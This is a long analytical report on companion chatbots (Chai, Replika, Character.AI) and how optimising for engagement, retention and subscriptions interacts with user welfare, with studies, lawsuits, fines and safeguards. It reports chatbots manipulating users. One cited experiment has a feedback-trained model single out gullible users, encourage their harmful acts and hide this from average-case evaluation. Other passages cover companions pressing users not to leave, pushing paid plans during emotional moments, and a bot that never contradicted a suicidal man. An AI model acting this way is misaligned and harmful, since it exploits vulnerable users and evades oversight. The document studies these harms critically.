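Irvine and colleagues report no measure of user welfare, such as mood, loneliness or adverse events. The groups in their month-long retention test were about a hundred times as large as those in the Therabot trial, so a short questionnaire at the start and end would have made the test one of the largest trials of a chatbot's effect on mental health.

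### A distressed user and two candidate replies

Suppose a woman writes late at night that she can't cope and has told nobody. The chatbot drafts four replies. Reply A offers to stay with her as long as she wants and asks her to describe everything that happened. Reply B thanks her for speaking up, suggests she phone her sister now, and gives a helpline number in case her sister doesn't answer.

The reward model predicts whether a user will send at least two more messages without asking for a different reply. Suppose 88 out of 100 users did so after replies like A, but only 30 did after replies like B, because many of the others put the phone down or called someone. A well-trained reward model would then score A at 0.88 and B at 0.30. If the other two drafts score 0.70 and 0.65, the app sends A. It always sends the draft with the highest score, even if the lead is only 0.01, and the score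 does not measure how the woman feels afterwards.

Now suppose the app sends reply B as the eleventh reply of the conversation. She answers that she will call her sister, the chatbot wishes her well in its twelfth reply, and she leaves and makes the call, which helps. With K = 2, the last two replies get a 0, so the referral counts as a failure in the company's data. Even if she came back grateful the next day, reply B would keep its 0, because the continuation label covers only a single conversation. If she had received reply A and talked until the sixtieth reply, A would have got a 1, even if she felt worse by then. Over many such conversations, the next reward model would learn to score referrals even lower.

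The figures are invented, and Irvine and colleagues give no scores for conversations about distress. Real users might respond to a referral more often than assumed here, which would narrow the gap. Best-of-N can also only select from the replies the chatbot drafts, so if none of the four candidates mentions a relative or a helpline, the user gets no referral, however the candidates are scored.

One remedy is for Chai to ask a sample of users the next day whether they felt better, and train a second model to predict the answer. Suppose this model predicts a 0.20 chance of feeling better after reply A and 0.70 after reply B. If the company multiplies this prediction by a weight w and adds it to the engagement score, A scores 0.88 + 0.20w and B scores 0.30 + 0.70w. With w = 1, A still scores higher, 1.08 to 1.00, so the company would send the same reply as before even though its score now includes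 welfare. B scores higher only when w is above 1.16.

A constraint would be more dependable. When a message suggests that the user is at risk, the app could consider only replies that refer her to a person or a helpline, and use the reward model to choose among them. It would then send Reply B whatever its engagement score, provided that it recognised the risk. Chai could also drop conversations that end after a referral from the training data. This would keep the reward model from learning to penalise referrals, but would not train it to favour them.

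### Experiments on training from user feedback

The example assumes that a chatbot will learn to do whatever users reward, even when that harms some of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained an open language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

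In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The model had already undergone safety training and at first gave almost entirely appropriate advice, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them. This result partly reflects the setup, because the simulated users rewarded that behaviour.

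More worryingly, when only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character, such as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged those users while advising everyone else properly. A company that looked at average behaviour would probably miss this, and the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language barely changed.

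Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Adding conventional safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better but sometimes produced subtler problems. In a booking task, for example, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking.

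These experiments involved no real people and optimized for approval rather than longer conversations. Chai's 2023 method is also milder, because best-of-N selects among a chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot. But Chai Research's *Applied Research* page now lists techniques that do change it, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the chatbot to produce replies that score well.

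Meta has run a comparable experiment on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which Meta AI chatbot replies would receive a heart, which users gave to about one reply in a thousand. They trained three versions of the chatbot, giving this "Love" score no weight, a small weight or a larger one alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the larger weight received 28% more hearts. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell.

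The Meta chatbot learned to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and follow-up questions fell by about half. Sometimes it said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. This happened because the chatbot was trained to earn heart reactions, which people tend to leave when they finish a conversation, so replies with a "bye" were twice as likely to get one. In an example from Han and colleagues, a reply that offered an unhappy user a list of resources scored higher than one that asked what was wrong.

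So training on user feedback does not always produce a chatbot that prolongs conversations. Chai's label counts ending a conversation as a failure, while Meta's often counts it as a success, and each company's optimisation followed its own label. Neither label measures whether the user is better off. To stop the needless goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, a constraint similar to the one that would keep reply B from being rejected. OpenAI also used thumbs-up data in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

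Chai trains its chatbot to keep people talking, but the evidence on whether longer use is good for them is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) tracked users over time and found that those who used social chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and that this sustained use was associated with lower well-being later. The effects were tiny, with coefficients of −0.02 to −0.03, and the study did not assign anyone to use a chatbot more, so it cannot establish that heavier use lowered well-being. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of how chatbots respond to extreme attachment, cites research on both sides, including two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

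### Chai's case that it sells entertainment

Irvine and colleagues argue that the inherent goal of a social chatbot is to be engaging and entertaining, which makes conversation length and retention the natural measures of its success. Chai Research says on its blog that people come to the app for engaging conversation, storytelling and role-play. On this view, expecting Chai to measure depression is like expecting a novelist or a games studio to do so.

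Beauchamp told Latent Space that people can say anything to a chatbot at three in the morning without being judged, and that they don't feel the remorse that follows an hour of scrolling through videos, because they are taking part. He said users with eating disorders and depression had told the company that the AI helped them. He also argued that consumers can't be tricked into staying, since anyone who gets bored can switch to a rival app in a moment.

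Users can easily switch away from Chai, which is a good reason to think that most of them enjoy it. This reasoning is weaker for users who are lonely or attached to a particular character, because they may stay for other reasons. The users who reported benefits may well be right, but the company heard from the people who stayed and had no comparison group.

The app's history also makes it hard to separate entertainment from support. Beauchamp's early bots offered news and recipes, and almost nobody used them. Then his sister built a therapist bot, and the next day he found that about 20 users had spent an average of 20 minutes each on the app. He decided that people wanted conversation. By early 2025, he said, Chai had 1.4 million daily users and a typical session lasted 90 minutes, compared with the 70 he estimated for TikTok.

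Long conversations also bring in money more directly. In 2022 the app limited nonpaying users to 70 messages a day, which gave anyone who wanted to talk longer a reason to subscribe. Chai Research names "monetization and engagement" on its applied research page as the metrics that rise when its AI improves.

Chai's later technical work still judged models by engagement and retention. Lu, Liu and colleagues had three small language models take turns at random within a conversation and found that the mixture beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both. They call such statistics "a meaningful and aligned measure" of a chatbot's quality. Beauchamp said that the company used to wait 30 days for retention results and now gets an answer in about three hours by having users rate the replies of competing models. A three-hour test cannot detect harm that builds up over weeks.

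### A death in Belgium and the safeguards that followed

In 2023 the newspaper La Libre reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversation with a character called Eliza on the Chai app. He was in his thirties and had two young children. *Belgian man's conversations with chatbot lead to suicide* describes him as a university researcher who was deeply worried about climate change and had grown increasingly isolated from his family. The first signs of trouble had appeared about two years earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023), whose headline mistakenly names ChatGPT instead of Chai. His widow shared the conversations with La Libre, which found that the chatbot had "never contradicted" him.

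His widow had been worried about him before the conversations began, but she believes he would not have taken his life without them. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reports that the psychiatrist who treated him agrees. Their judgement deserves weight because they knew him, but a single case cannot establish what would have happened without the conversations. The reports also don't show whether the reward model had selected any of the replies he received, and a language model can be too agreeable without a reward model.

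Chai's founder told La Libre that the team was working to make the AI safer, and that users who expressed suicidal thoughts would now see a message directing them to prevention services. If the message appears regardless of the reward model's scores, it is the kind of constraint that would change the outcome for the distressed user. Mathieu Michel, Belgium's secretary of state for digitalisation, called the death "a grave precedent" and said he would act to prevent misuse of AI.

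Chai Research published two papers on safety in the spring and summer of 2023. In April, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) reported that moderating a chatbot can increase retention, although heavy-handed moderation seems to put people off. This supports using mild safeguards, but the measure of success was again retention.

In June 2023, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues described in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* how the company screens new characters and uploaded images, logs conversations and reviews some of them. They describe no crisis referral. They measured safety as the share of all words in users' conversations that appear on a list of words related to hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The share fell after major updates, and they concluded that the model was safe to deploy. This measure could miss a chatbot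 urging a user to stop confiding in his wife, since that advice need not contain any listed words, and giving him the number of a suicide-prevention line might slightly raise the share.

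## Replika: subscriptions, goodbye messages and claims of benefit

Replika is a companion app with a free version and paid subscriptions. The San Francisco company Luka launched it in 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, hoped it would give lonely people a supportive friend who was always there (Chow, 2025, *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*). Each user designs a companion, which can play the part of a friend, mentor, romantic partner or therapist. Luka counts more than 42 million registered users, including people who signed up years ago and left (Ellerton, 2026, *Are Chatbots Better Partners?*). De Freitas gives a figure of 2.5 million active users, about 6% of that total.

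### How much a renewal is worth

Replika's free version includes about 100 messages, a short voice call and a few selfies (pictures of the companion). The Plus plan costs $79.99 a year and includes unlimited text chat. Max costs $89.99 and adds more call time and more selfies each week. These prices come from *Replika AI Companion*, a software directory's page that cites Replika's website as of 3 December 2026.

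A subscriber's value to the company depends on how many times that person renews. Imagine a companion app that charges $10 a month, where a share r of subscribers renews each month. Everyone pays for the first month, a share r pays for the second, r² for the third, and so on. The average number of months a subscriber pays for is therefore:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If 92% renew each month, the average subscriber pays for 1 / 0.08 = 12.5 months, or $125 at $10 a month. If 90% renew, the average is 1 / 0.10 = 10 months, or $100. This two-point fall in the renewal rate costs the company a fifth of its revenue from each subscriber. These averages are based on the same share leaving every month, but in practice new subscribers usually quit faster than old ones.

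Now suppose this app has 125,000 subscribers and gains 10,000 a month. If 92% renew each month, the total stays steady. The company then adds a safeguard that, after an hour of conversation, suggests a break and asks whether the user has talked to a friend that day. As a result, two more subscribers in every hundred cancel each month. After one month the company has lost 2,500 subscribers, or 2%. After a year the loss is 14%, and it eventually approaches 20%. To keep 125,000 subscribers, the company would need to attract 12,500 new ones a month instead of 10,000.

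Some people who cancel may have gone back to their friends, and others may have found the question patronising, but the company records both groups in its accounts as lost subscribers.

A safeguard can also increase revenue by the same arithmetic. If it made users trust the app more, and monthly renewal rose from 92% to 93%, the average subscription would last 14.3 months and bring in 14% more.

Replika's yearly plans reduce the revenue it would lose from a safeguard. If half of its subscribers renewed each year, the average subscriber would pay for two years, or about $160. If a safeguard cut that share to 45%, the average would be 1.8 years, or about $145. A subscriber who stops using the app mid-plan has already paid for the full year, so the company loses nothing until the renewal date. These renewal rates are invented, and Replika's own could be quite different.

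### Why a subscription company may not want heavy use

Once a subscriber has paid a flat fee, each further reply adds to the company's computing costs without bringing in revenue. The Plus plan works out at $6.67 a month. If each reply costs a twentieth of a cent to generate, a subscriber who gets 20 replies a day costs the company 30 cents a month, while one who gets 500 a day costs $7.50, more than the subscription brings in. The company therefore makes the most profit from subscribers who talk for a few minutes a day and renew for years.

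De Freitas describes interviews with 14 Replika users, whose daily sessions lasted from minutes to hours. Some kept the app open while they worked. Replika's prices seem to reflect its costs. Text chat is unlimited on the paid plans, but the more expensive plan offers more calls and selfies, which probably cost more to produce.

A subscription company needs customers to use its app enough to renew, since people who never open an app have little reason to keep paying for it. An app that shows advertisements can earn more from every extra minute of use. These incentives overlap but are different, and many companion apps have both because they combine subscriptions, advertisements and smaller purchases.

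### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Users often tell the chatbot when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, examined how companion apps respond.

The researchers first measured how often people say goodbye by searching three sets of conversations for 60 common expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". A farewell appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a newer companion designed for wellbeing. In an earlier experiment with a companion built for research, the share was 11.8%. Among the longest conversations, the share exceeded half. The researchers take this as a sign that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye. That may be true, but they searched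 whole conversations, and longer ones have more places where a word like "bye" could appear.

Next, the researchers audited six popular apps, sending 200 farewells to each. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a prepared goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they agreed almost every time.

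PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of the farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37% for the five apps other than Flourish in the latest version of their paper, after reporting 43% in an earlier version. The abstract describes the 37% as a share of all 1,200 farewells, but that figure excludes the 200 sent to Flourish. With those included, the share is 31%.

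The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. Some replies evidently used more than one, because the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
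| Teaser (fear of missing out) | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as if the user were staying | 3% |

The total depends on which tactics are counted. The most common was a mild one, asking "You're leaving already?", which a friendly host might well ask a guest. If only emotional neglect and restraint are counted, the total is at most 13% of the five apps' replies, which is still about one goodbye in eight.

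The audit also can't show that anyone designed these replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they come from the developers' instructions, training, or some other effect of how companies adapt their models. How an app earns money doesn't explain the pattern well either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements at the time, yet Chai, which had trained its chatbot on whether users kept talking, had the lowest rate of the five.

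Some of the differences may come from the characters, because on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI the researchers picked popular characters at random, and their personalities vary. On Replika they opened a new account for every conversation, so the 31% applies to new users, not long-term subscribers. The result for Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a social purpose, and was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras.

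### Why people stayed after saying goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested these replies in an experiment with 1,161 US adults. Each participant talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

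All five tactics kept people longer. After an ordinary goodbye, participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed 16 seconds. After the teaser, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed 98 seconds. After the other four tactics, they sent 0.93 to 1.59 messages and stayed 42 to 63 seconds.

The paper's headline finding that manipulative goodbyes raise engagement by "up to 14×" refers to the teaser, which added 3.37 messages and about 82 seconds. The increase in messages is more than 14 times the control group's average, mainly because almost nobody in that group wrote anything more.

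Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to. A real user who had somewhere to be might ignore the teaser, while one who loved their companion might stay much longer than a paid participant with no attachment to the chatbot. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the wording of a single reply can delay people, but it provides little evidence of how long it would delay Replika's users.

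Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain why the teaser worked. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry people sent a quick protest and left. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the increase.

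The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered the manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. A third of those who answered the restraint message objected, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" Everyone who answered the teaser showed curiosity.

In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the teaser worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. This time the curiosity ratings accounted for only about 0.3 of an extra message and six or seven extra seconds per person, a small part of an effect like the one in the first experiment. The rest may not require any strong feeling, since most people will ask what it is when someone has one more thing to say.

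Long-term users might respond differently. In the later review, De Freitas argues that a companion that appears upset makes people want to look after it, as they would a person in distress, and that leaving then feels like abandoning someone. He also predicts that clingy goodbyes will do more to stop attached users from leaving than to stop strangers. The first experiment found no role for guilt, but its participants spent only fifteen minutes with Jessie, so it is a poor test of a theory about attachment.

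### Which goodbyes make people want to quit

A reply that delays a user from ending a conversation may later lead them to cancel their subscription. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 US adults a short exchange in which a user said goodbye to an imaginary companion app and the app replied. Participants then rated, on a 100-point scale, how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

Participants' average intention to leave the app was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the restraint message, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. It was 43 after the teaser and 48 after the reply about leaving too soon, neither reliably different from the neutral reply. Participants rated the teaser as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they seem to have noticed the tactic without minding it enough to leave. These were intentions about a fictional app, and real cancellations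 might follow a different pattern.

Still, the results show how a message could increase hours of use but reduce renewal. In the first experiment, the restraint message added 47 seconds of conversation. If such messages also cut monthly renewal from 92% to 90%, the average subscription would last 10 months instead of 12.5. The company would lose a fifth of its subscription revenue in return for less than a minute of chat, which itself costs money to provide. A company that cared about renewal would drop these messages, but it would have no such reason to drop the teaser, which kept people the longest and did not make them want to quit.

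### What users and experiments say about benefit

Luka advertises its companions as "Always on your side". Ellerton reports that on Replika's website, a user named Sarah Trainor says her companion, Bud, taught her to give and accept love again and helped her through the pandemic and personal losses. Accounts like hers are evidence that the app matters a lot to some people. But a company chooses which accounts to publish, so these accounts can't establish how common such experiences are.

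Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. According to De Freitas's summary, 30 of them (3%) reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. They volunteered this in answers to open-ended questions, which makes the reports more convincing and means that others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. The 3% is a share of all the students, so the share among those who had suicidal thoughts must be higher. About 90% of the sample were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations, and the 30 were more likely than the other users to be depressed.

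The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 30 would have recovered anyway or turned to someone else. It also didn't reach people who had got worse and left the app. A person who stops having suicidal thoughts would not necessarily have acted on them, so the finding doesn't support the claim, sometimes made, that 3% of users were saved from suicide.

Users have also reported that companion chatbots encouraged suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to research cited by Chow. User reports of benefit or harm can't establish whether the app prevents more crises than it causes.

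De Freitas, Puntoni and colleagues did use comparison groups in their experiments on loneliness. According to De Freitas, people's loneliness fell more after talking to an AI companion than after watching YouTube, writing a journal, using a task-focused AI assistant or doing nothing, and about as much as after talking to a human stranger. The main reason seems to have been that people felt heard.

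These researchers also had 314 people talk to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Each session reduced loneliness, but the effect did not build up from day to day. People were assigned to the companion at random, so this is good evidence that such conversations reduce loneliness for a while. The researchers built the companion themselves with GPT-4, so the result supports the general idea behind Replika more than it supports the product.

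Comparing a chatbot with a stranger is also an easy test. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had participants text either a companion chatbot or a randomly chosen human peer every day, and texting the human reduced loneliness more. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, both of which would have favoured the human.

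Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested Replika itself over a longer period. They randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games on their own device for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and paid them $110 for completing the trial. Participants answered questionnaires on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, including a 20-item loneliness scale and an 18-item scale of social health, which includes belonging to a community.

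Overall, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Word games were a better comparison than a waiting list, because both groups then had a pleasant daily task. But the trial was small, and if each group had about 90 people, it would usually have missed an effect size below roughly 0.4. Therapy chatbots reduced depression with an effect size of 0.31 in the 2026 meta-analysis, so this trial could have missed a benefit or harm of that size.

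Guingrich and Graziano found that participants who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with other people. The researchers call this a possible cause for concern. However, their measure of impact ignores whether the effect was good or bad. Participants rated it from harmful to helpful on a scale where 4 was neutral, and the researchers counted how far each answer was from 4, so a 1 and a 7 both scored 3. The finding therefore means that people who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to feel more affected, for better or worse.

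The trial also tested whether Replika was unusually habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to De Freitas. This is evidence against the idea that companion apps hook almost anyone who tries them, but it doesn't rule out dependence in the people who seek out Replika, who may be lonelier than volunteers from a research website.

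The results of the loneliness experiments and the trial are compatible, because a conversation with a companion can make someone feel better for an evening and leave them no less lonely three weeks later. Temporary comfort can be worthwhile. It also suits a subscription business very well, because the need persists and the user has a reason to return every evening. High renewal rates would show that people value the comfort, but not that they are becoming less lonely.

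### The American complaint and the Italian fine

In January 2025 the advocacy groups Tech Justice Law Project, Young People's Alliance and Encode asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, to investigate Luka. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's summary, *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Replika's advertisements promised therapeutic benefits that no clinical research had validated. The groups also accused Luka of misstating scientific studies and publishing testimonials from people who did not exist, some with real people's social media details attached. They said several advertisements targeted teenagers, although the app is meant for adults.

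The complaint also objects to how Replika sells subscriptions to free users. It alleges that a companion sends a blurred "romantic" image and that the app offers the premium version when the user taps it. Companions also allegedly bring up the paid plan during emotionally or sexually charged conversations, Chow reports. A prompt like this uses the user's attachment to sell the subscription. Encode called Replika "a manipulative platform engineered to exploit users".

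Researchers have since found similar features across the industry. AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from Trinity College Dublin, counts 276 dark patterns in five of the most popular companion apps. Dark patterns are design features that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. The brief infers from the apps' design that these patterns are likely meant to increase engagement, encourage users to disclose personal information and promote paid features, but a count of features can't show what the companies intended.

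The complaint's accusations are unproven. Those about advertising would be the easiest to settle, because the FTC could ask Luka for its research and to identify the people behind the testimonials. The claim that Replika's design makes users emotionally dependent is harder to prove, and the 21-day trial offers little evidence that this happens to people in general. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. In 2024, Kuyda answered some earlier criticisms by saying that no company can anticipate everything people say in a chat, and that the technology had made the app much better.

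The FTC does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint by December 2026. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children and teenagers, but Engadget's *The FTC is investigating companies that make AI companion chatbots* lists seven companies that received questions, and Luka is not among them.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to suspend its service in the country, citing risks to children. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine against Luka. According to *AI*, the Garante's statement on the decision, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data at the time of the suspension, and its privacy policy was inadequate. The company claimed to exclude children but did not verify users' ages, either at registration or later. It has since introduced age checks, but the Garante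 still found them deficient in several respects.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Replika's developer, Luka, $5.6 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). The Garante also ordered Luka to comply with data protection law and opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its language model. Replika did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

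Luka has appealed, and the Garante's website still listed the appeal as pending in May 2026. No ruling appears to have followed. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the court based its ruling on the role of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, so the ruling does not decide Luka's case.

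The fine concerns personal data and children's access to the app. The Garante did not rule on whether Replika helps or harms its users' mental health, or on how the app responds when they say goodbye. Its findings on age checks are still relevant to safeguards. Luka had no effective age check, even though its own rules excluded children, and such a check would have turned away some users.

### The removal of erotic role-play in 2023

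Users can also suffer when a company restricts a companion. In 2023 Luka removed a feature that let users have erotic conversations with their Replikas, a restriction that a regulator or a worried parent might ask for.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2026) compared what Replika users wrote on Reddit before and after the change. As De Freitas describes it, posts became sadder and more negative, and contained more language associated with poor mental health. Some users wrote that their companion's whole personality had gone. The researchers found a similar but milder reaction when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. After both updates, people who had written about the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

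People who post on Reddit about an update are probably more upset than those who don't, and a change in their wording is not enough to diagnose anyone. But the team also surveyed Replika users directly, and their answers help explain the grief. Users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member. When asked to imagine losing various things, they expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. They expected to mourn only a beloved pet more. ChatGPT users felt less close to the chatbot than to any of the people they were asked about.

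This evidence supports introducing safeguards carefully rather than avoiding them. De Freitas recommends that designers keep what makes a companion dependable, such as constant availability and an empathetic manner, and avoid abrupt updates. A company that wanted to remove a feature could announce the date, explain what would stay the same, close the feature to new users, and then phase it out for existing ones. It could also ask a sample of users about their mood before and after the change, because cancellations alone would not show whether the people who left were grieving or relieved.

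Replika now says it limits explicit romantic content and warns users against emotional dependence, according to Desde Abajo's *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado* (2026). Comments on user forums suggest that people still develop feelings for their companions. People can be fond of a companion without depending on it, so these feelings alone don't show that the warnings have failed. A useful warning would help users notice when they start to depend on it.

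## Character.AI: teenage users, lawsuits and later safeguards

Character.AI is a companion platform where users create characters, including fictional heroes, mentors, romantic partners and therapists, and publish them for other people to talk to. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In court filings, the company describes its product as entertainment, as Chai Research does.

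Until November 2025, teenagers could have open-ended conversations with these characters. The company's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts, according to a Kentucky state complaint cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). More than 2.1 million accounts, about one in ten, are registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The real share is probably higher, because a child who entered an adult's date of birth would count as an adult.

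In 2023 Character.AI reported that its active users spent about two hours a day on the platform. Adults surveyed later for *Living with AI Companions* reported much less, with an average answer between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes" a day. The survey included people who had barely opened the app that week, which may explain some of the difference. Neither figure shows how long teenagers spent on the platform.

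### What the families alleged

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide that February at 14. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Setzer had suffered a breakdown connected with a character he treated as a romantic and sexual partner. Garcia alleged that the company had made its product addictive and offered it to children without adequate protection. She has also said that her son saw no message directing him to a crisis line.

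Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024, alleging that its characters had exposed a young girl to sexual content and encouraged a 17-year-old boy to harm himself. More families sued in Colorado and New York in September 2025, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, who had died by suicide at 13. When the company later filed for bankruptcy, CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* described several lawsuits from families who blamed the platform for teenagers' suicides or self-harm.

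As in the Belgian case, stored conversations can't prove what a child would have done without the app. To win, the families would have had to show that the product contributed to the harm, and the company could have pointed to other causes.

### The ruling on speech and the settlements

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, covers what its chatbots write. American courts have often rejected lawsuits that blamed films, songs or video games for a death, partly on free-speech grounds. If the argument had succeeded, most of the case would have ended before the company had to hand over evidence.

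In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output is speech. The company had compared its product to games and films, but she wanted an explanation of why text generated by a language model should count as expression. She let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. She also allowed product-liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not claims about the ideas that characters expressed. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

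This ruling is narrow. When judges consider a request to dismiss, they assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and ask whether those facts could support a claim. Conway left the speech question open for later in the case, and her decision does not bind other courts. In practice, the company had to keep defending itself.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired the company's founders and was also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The parties did not disclose the terms. A settlement is not an admission of liability, and companies often settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Because Garcia's case never reached trial, no court decided whether a character's messages had contributed to a death or whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Similar questions remain unresolved in families' lawsuits against OpenAI.

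### Characters posing as psychiatrists

States have also sued the company. Kentucky sued in January 2026, and Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over characters that presented themselves as licensed psychiatrists.

Pennsylvania's allegation should be easier to prove than a family's claim about a death. The state can produce the conversation in which a character claims to be licensed and check the official register. It doesn't need to show what would have happened to a particular user without the chatbot.

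In the company's defence, users create most of the characters, and it labels them as fictional. In December 2024 it added warnings to characters with words such as "therapist" or "doctor" in their names, telling users not to rely on them for professional advice. But a character that claims to hold a licence contradicts the warning beside it. The company could easily test which one users believe by showing the same conversation to two groups, one with the warning and one without, and asking whether the character was a real psychiatrist. It does not appear to have published any such test.

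The dispute also shows a weakness in judging chatbots by their intended use. Woebot's maker ran randomised trials and still struggled to meet the FDA's requirements, while Character.AI offered therapist characters to millions of people as entertainment without running any.

### The safeguards and what came before them

The company added most of its main safeguards within about a year of Garcia's lawsuit.

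| Date | Safeguard | Events shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pop-up with a crisis line for users who mention suicide or self-harm | Garcia's lawsuit |
| December 2024 | Separate model for minors, and a notice after an hour of use | The Texas lawsuit |
| March 2025 | Weekly reports to parents | The company's promise of parental controls in December |
| October 2025 | Announcement that open-ended chat for under-18s would end by 25 November | More family lawsuits, and questions from regulators |

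These dates suggest, but don't prove, that the company was responding to legal pressure. When it announced its safety changes, at about the time Garcia sued, it said the crisis pop-up was already in place. It may also have been preparing other safeguards before the lawsuits.

The pop-up responded to certain phrases, so it could miss a teenager who wrote about suicide indirectly. Character.AI could have counted how many users saw the message and how many followed the link, but it does not appear to have published either number, or any check of how often the software missed someone at risk.

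Character.AI intended its model for minors to make sexual and other sensitive replies less likely. In 2025 the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative had adults test the platform with accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation, or about one every four and a half minutes. This is good evidence that much harmful material still got through. But the groups chose the characters and decided what counted as harmful, and they did not run the same conversations on adult accounts or on the earlier model. The test therefore can't show how much the new model helped.

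The hourly notice would have been the easiest safeguard to evaluate. The company could have shown it to a random half of users and compared how soon the two groups stopped chatting and how they felt the next day. No such results appear to be public.

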